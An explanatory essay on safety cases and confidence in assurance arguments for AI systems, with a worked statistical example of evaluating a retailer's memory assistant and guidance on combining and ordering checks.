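AI developers have adopted safety cases since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The claim was that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This would require it to detect a new kind of attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days, and take the system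 offline within one more day. Barrett and colleagues were 48%, 81% and 56% confident in these steps. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the overall confidence is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%.

The three percentages are personal judgements, so the 22% is too. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest step. Making the revision step certain would raise the 22% only to 27%, while making detection certain would raise it to 45%. Barrett and colleagues expect high confidence to be even harder to reach for a complete safety case than for this fragment.

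Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases and found that all of them could give implausible results. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier methods multiplied together the confidence values for each piece of evidence, so deleting some evidence could raise the overall confidence. They no longer recommend it for general use.

Feakins and colleagues object that many AI safety cases treat a finished model as safe because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. They also point to a published AI safety case that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument to connect the two.

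Others doubt that safety cases are useful at all. Greenblatt thinks they have bad effects on developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case involves gathering evidence from early development until the system is retired, though they accept that a badly made one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. Their reply answers the objection to safety cases in principle, but neither it nor an example argument can show that AI developers who write safety cases build safer systems.

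### Which method suits which claim

The table matches the seven kinds of claim to the four methods, on the assumption that reviewers and testers do their work well.

| Claim | Architectural review | Soak test | Internal consistency analysis | Comparative evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something cannot happen | Can establish: if it covers every route and the running system matches the design | Can refute only: one occurrence is enough | Can refute only: one forbidden record is enough | Can refute only: one occurrence is enough |
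| The system runs for a stated time | Supports in part: finds missing backups and capacity | Can establish: with enough hours at a realistic load | Can refute only: gaps in records reveal hidden failures | Does not bear on it: runs are short |
| It contradicts itself no more than a stated rate | Supports in part: a single store of facts removes one cause | Supports in part: shows whether the rate grows, if testers keep asking | Can establish: with enough randomly chosen questions | Does not bear on it: each task has its own score |
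| It performs at a stated level | Can refute only: the design may lack the capacity | Supports in part: shows whether the level lasts, if someone scores the answers | Can refute only: contradictions prove a minimum number of errors | Can establish: for tasks like those tested |
| It is better than an alternative | Supports in part: offers a mechanism, not a measured difference | Supports in part: compares endurance, if both systems run | Supports in part: consistency sometimes goes with accuracy | Can establish: if nothing else differs |
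| It lacks an ability | Supports in part: theorems rule out a few tasks | Can refute only: one success is enough | Does not bear on it: an able system can be inconsistent | Supports in part: failures count after a serious effort at elicitation |
| It will do well in real use | Supports in part: finds foreseeable problems | Supports in part: if the load is realistic | Can refute only: live records may reveal failures | Supports in part: test tasks differ from real ones |

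In the last row, the strongest evidence would come from a comparison that uses real customers instead of test tasks.

### A verdict on the memory assistant

Suppose the retailer has four results, all of them invented for this example:

- Reviewers find that the storage layer checks the customer's identity every time the assistant reads a note.
- The assistant runs for 240 hours without a failure.
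- Testers ask 1,000 separate pairs of reworded questions about stored facts, and the two answers contradict each other in 20 pairs.
- On the same 500 tasks, the assistant completes 62% with memory and 58% without it.

The first claim was that one customer's notes never reach another. If the identity check works as designed, the assistant can read only notes filed under the current customer's account. Misfiled notes and copies held elsewhere could still leak, so the easiest way to settle the claim is to extend the review to the code that files notes and to every place that holds a copy. The retailer should then put a unique made-up phrase in one test account and search for it in everything the other accounts receive. This search can't prove that notes never leak, but it can reveal that the running system differs from the design.

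The soak test does not support the claim that the assistant runs for 30 days without a restart. If failures occur at random, 240 hours without one give a lower limit of about 80 hours on the mean time to failure. A system with an 80-hour mean would last 30 days about once in 8,000 attempts. The run is also weak evidence by the ratio above. An assistant with a 90% chance of lasting 30 days would last 240 hours 97% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would do so 79% of the time, so the ratio is only 1.2.

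The retailer's next step depends on what it means by the claim. To show that the assistant can last 30 days, it could let the same run continue for another 480 hours. To show that the assistant has a 90% chance of lasting that long, the retailer needs 29 clean 30-day runs, which 29 copies could complete in a month. It might be cheaper still to drop the claim and restart the assistant every few nights, provided a restart loses no notes.

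The third claim, that answers agree across different wordings, is false as stated because 20 pairs of answers contradict each other. The contradiction rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. Each contradictory pair contains at least one wrong answer, and no answer belongs to two pairs, so at least 20 of the 2,000 answers are wrong. This assumes that the rewordings kept the same meaning and that nobody changed the stored facts between the two questions, which a tester can check by reading the 20 pairs.

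These results set no upper limit on the number of wrong answers, because both answers in a matching pair may be wrong. The retailer could get an upper limit by checking 100 randomly chosen matching pairs against outside records, such as signed delivery receipts. If all 100 were right, it could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of matching pairs are wrong.

The fourth claim was that the assistant completes more tasks with memory than without it. If the tasks are independent, the paired interval for the gain is about +1 to +7 points, which supports the claim for tasks of this kind. But if the 500 tasks concern only 20 fictional customers, the interval may well include zero. The retailer can check this without new runs by recalculating the interval with customers as the units. If the logs show that the version with memory used more retries or tokens, the retailer also needs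 to rerun the version without memory, allowing it as many retries and tokens.

None of the results can show whether the assistant is dependable in real use, because the retailer hasn't said what "dependable" means. Suppose the retailer decides that no more than one customer in ten should have to come back about the same problem. It could let the assistant serve 400 randomly chosen customers, with a low limit on the refunds it can give. If 24 came back, the rate would be 6%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 9%. That would support the claim that the assistant is dependable for the mix of requests at that time of year.

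Until it has run these tests, the retailer should rewrite its claims:

| Original claim | Claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| One customer's notes never reach another customer | By design, the assistant can read only notes filed under the current customer's account. We have not yet reviewed how it files notes or where copies go. |
| The assistant runs for 30 days without a restart | The assistant ran once for 240 hours without a failure, at the load we tested. |
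| Its answers about stored facts agree across different wordings | Its answers contradicted each other in 2% of 1,000 pairs of reworded questions. |
| It completes more tasks than the same model without memory | It completed 62% of 500 test tasks with memory and 58% without. We have not yet allowed for similarities between tasks for the same customer. |
| It is dependable in real use | We have not yet tested it with real customers. |

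### When two checks share an assumption

A second check adds the most confidence when it can fail for different reasons from the first. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) considers a program that should contain no unreachable code (instructions that can never run). Testing gives 95% confidence that there is none, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the two checks together give 99.5% confidence. If static analysis only removes doubts that testing has already removed, confidence stays at 95%. The possible range is wider for weak checks, since two checks that each give 49% confidence could together give anything from 49% to 98%.

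Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that the assessor is only 90% confident that the checks are independent enough. They multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. This seems too pessimistic, since testing alone gave 95%. If the worst case is complete overlap, the confidence should be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

A shared assumption sets a limit that further checks of the same kind cannot remove. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, give the example of a protection system that responds correctly to 4,603 test demands in a row. This supports 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the test demands resemble real ones. If α is the doubt that remains after the test and d is the doubt about this assumption, the total doubt could be as high as

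α(1 − d) + d.

When α and d are both 1%, the total doubt is about 2%, twice the doubt from the test alone. More test demands reduce α but leave d unchanged, so a doubt of 1% could remain even after a million demands.

The retailer has the same problem if its soak test and its comparison use the same fictional customers. If real customers ask for different things, both results will be misleading. A third test with those fictional customers won't reveal this, but a small trial with real customers could.

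Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a system that passes both a long test and a formal verification. Doubt about the specification affects both checks, because the verification relies on the specification directly and the testers use it to judge the results. In one fairly plausible example, adding the verification reduced the remaining doubt to a third. Littlewood and Wright also found that a successful second check can sometimes lower confidence.

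This could happen if the specification is too lenient. In this invented example, the system passes its tests and then verification.

| Possibility | Probability before verification | Chance of passing verification | Probability after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound specification, good system | 89% | 50% | 82% |
| Sound specification, bad system | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lenient specification, good system | 5% | 100% | 9% |
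| Lenient specification, bad system | 5% | 100% | 9% |

Passing lowers the probability that the system is good from 94% to 91%, because it makes it more likely that the specification is lenient. Littlewood and Wright leave open whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

### When methods disagree

Results that appear to conflict often concern different claims. The assistant can contradict itself in 2% of pairs and still complete more tasks with memory than without. The results may also come from different configured systems, for instance if the developer updated the model between two tests. The retailer should rule out both explanations before it looks for a mistake.

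If two results conflict over the same claim, the retailer should not average them. As Bloomfield and Littlewood point out, a single failure in testing refutes a claim that a program has no faults, even if that claim rests on a mathematical proof. Similarly, if a customer receives someone else's note, some premise of the retailer's structural argument is false, and the engineers have to find out which one.

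But the failure may be a false alarm. Bloomfield and Rushby model testing in which the method of judging results is sometimes wrong. With the probabilities they made up for the example, a system that fails its tests has a 59% chance of being correct. Requiring a specification that is easier to test against lowers this to 36%. Before the retailer rebuilds anything, it should try to reproduce the failure and check how the testers scored it.

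### Which checks to run first

Cheap checks should usually come first. The agent in *VReAct* runs free checks, written as ordinary code, before calling a language model to judge the work. In the pilot study, the free checks produced eight of the nine corrections. Running them first inflated their share, because the model judged only work that had already passed them, but each error they caught saved the cost of a model judgement.

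A more expensive check may be more likely to find a serious flaw, so the retailer has to weigh that chance against the cost. Suppose a design review costs $2,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that stops the release, while a trial with customers costs $20,000 and has a 50% chance. The expected cost is $2,000 + 0.7 × $20,000 = $16,000 if the review comes first and $20,000 + 0.5 × $2,000 = $21,000 if the trial does. When the chances are independent and any serious flaw stops the release, the order with the lowest expected cost starts with the check that has the highest chance per dollar of finding a serious flaw.

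Design reviews are also best done early, because the flaws they reveal often lead to changes in the system, and earlier test results then apply only to an old version. The retailer should begin by reading the code that files notes, examining the 20 contradictory pairs and recalculating the interval for the comparison, none of which needs a new run. It can then freeze the version it intends to release and start the soak test, which takes weeks but little staff time. The trial should come last, because any remaining faults will affect real customers.

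The priorities change if customers are already using the assistant. Barrett and colleagues note that settling a defeater sooner can shorten the time during which a system may do harm. The retailer should then investigate a suspected leak of notes before an easier question about response times.
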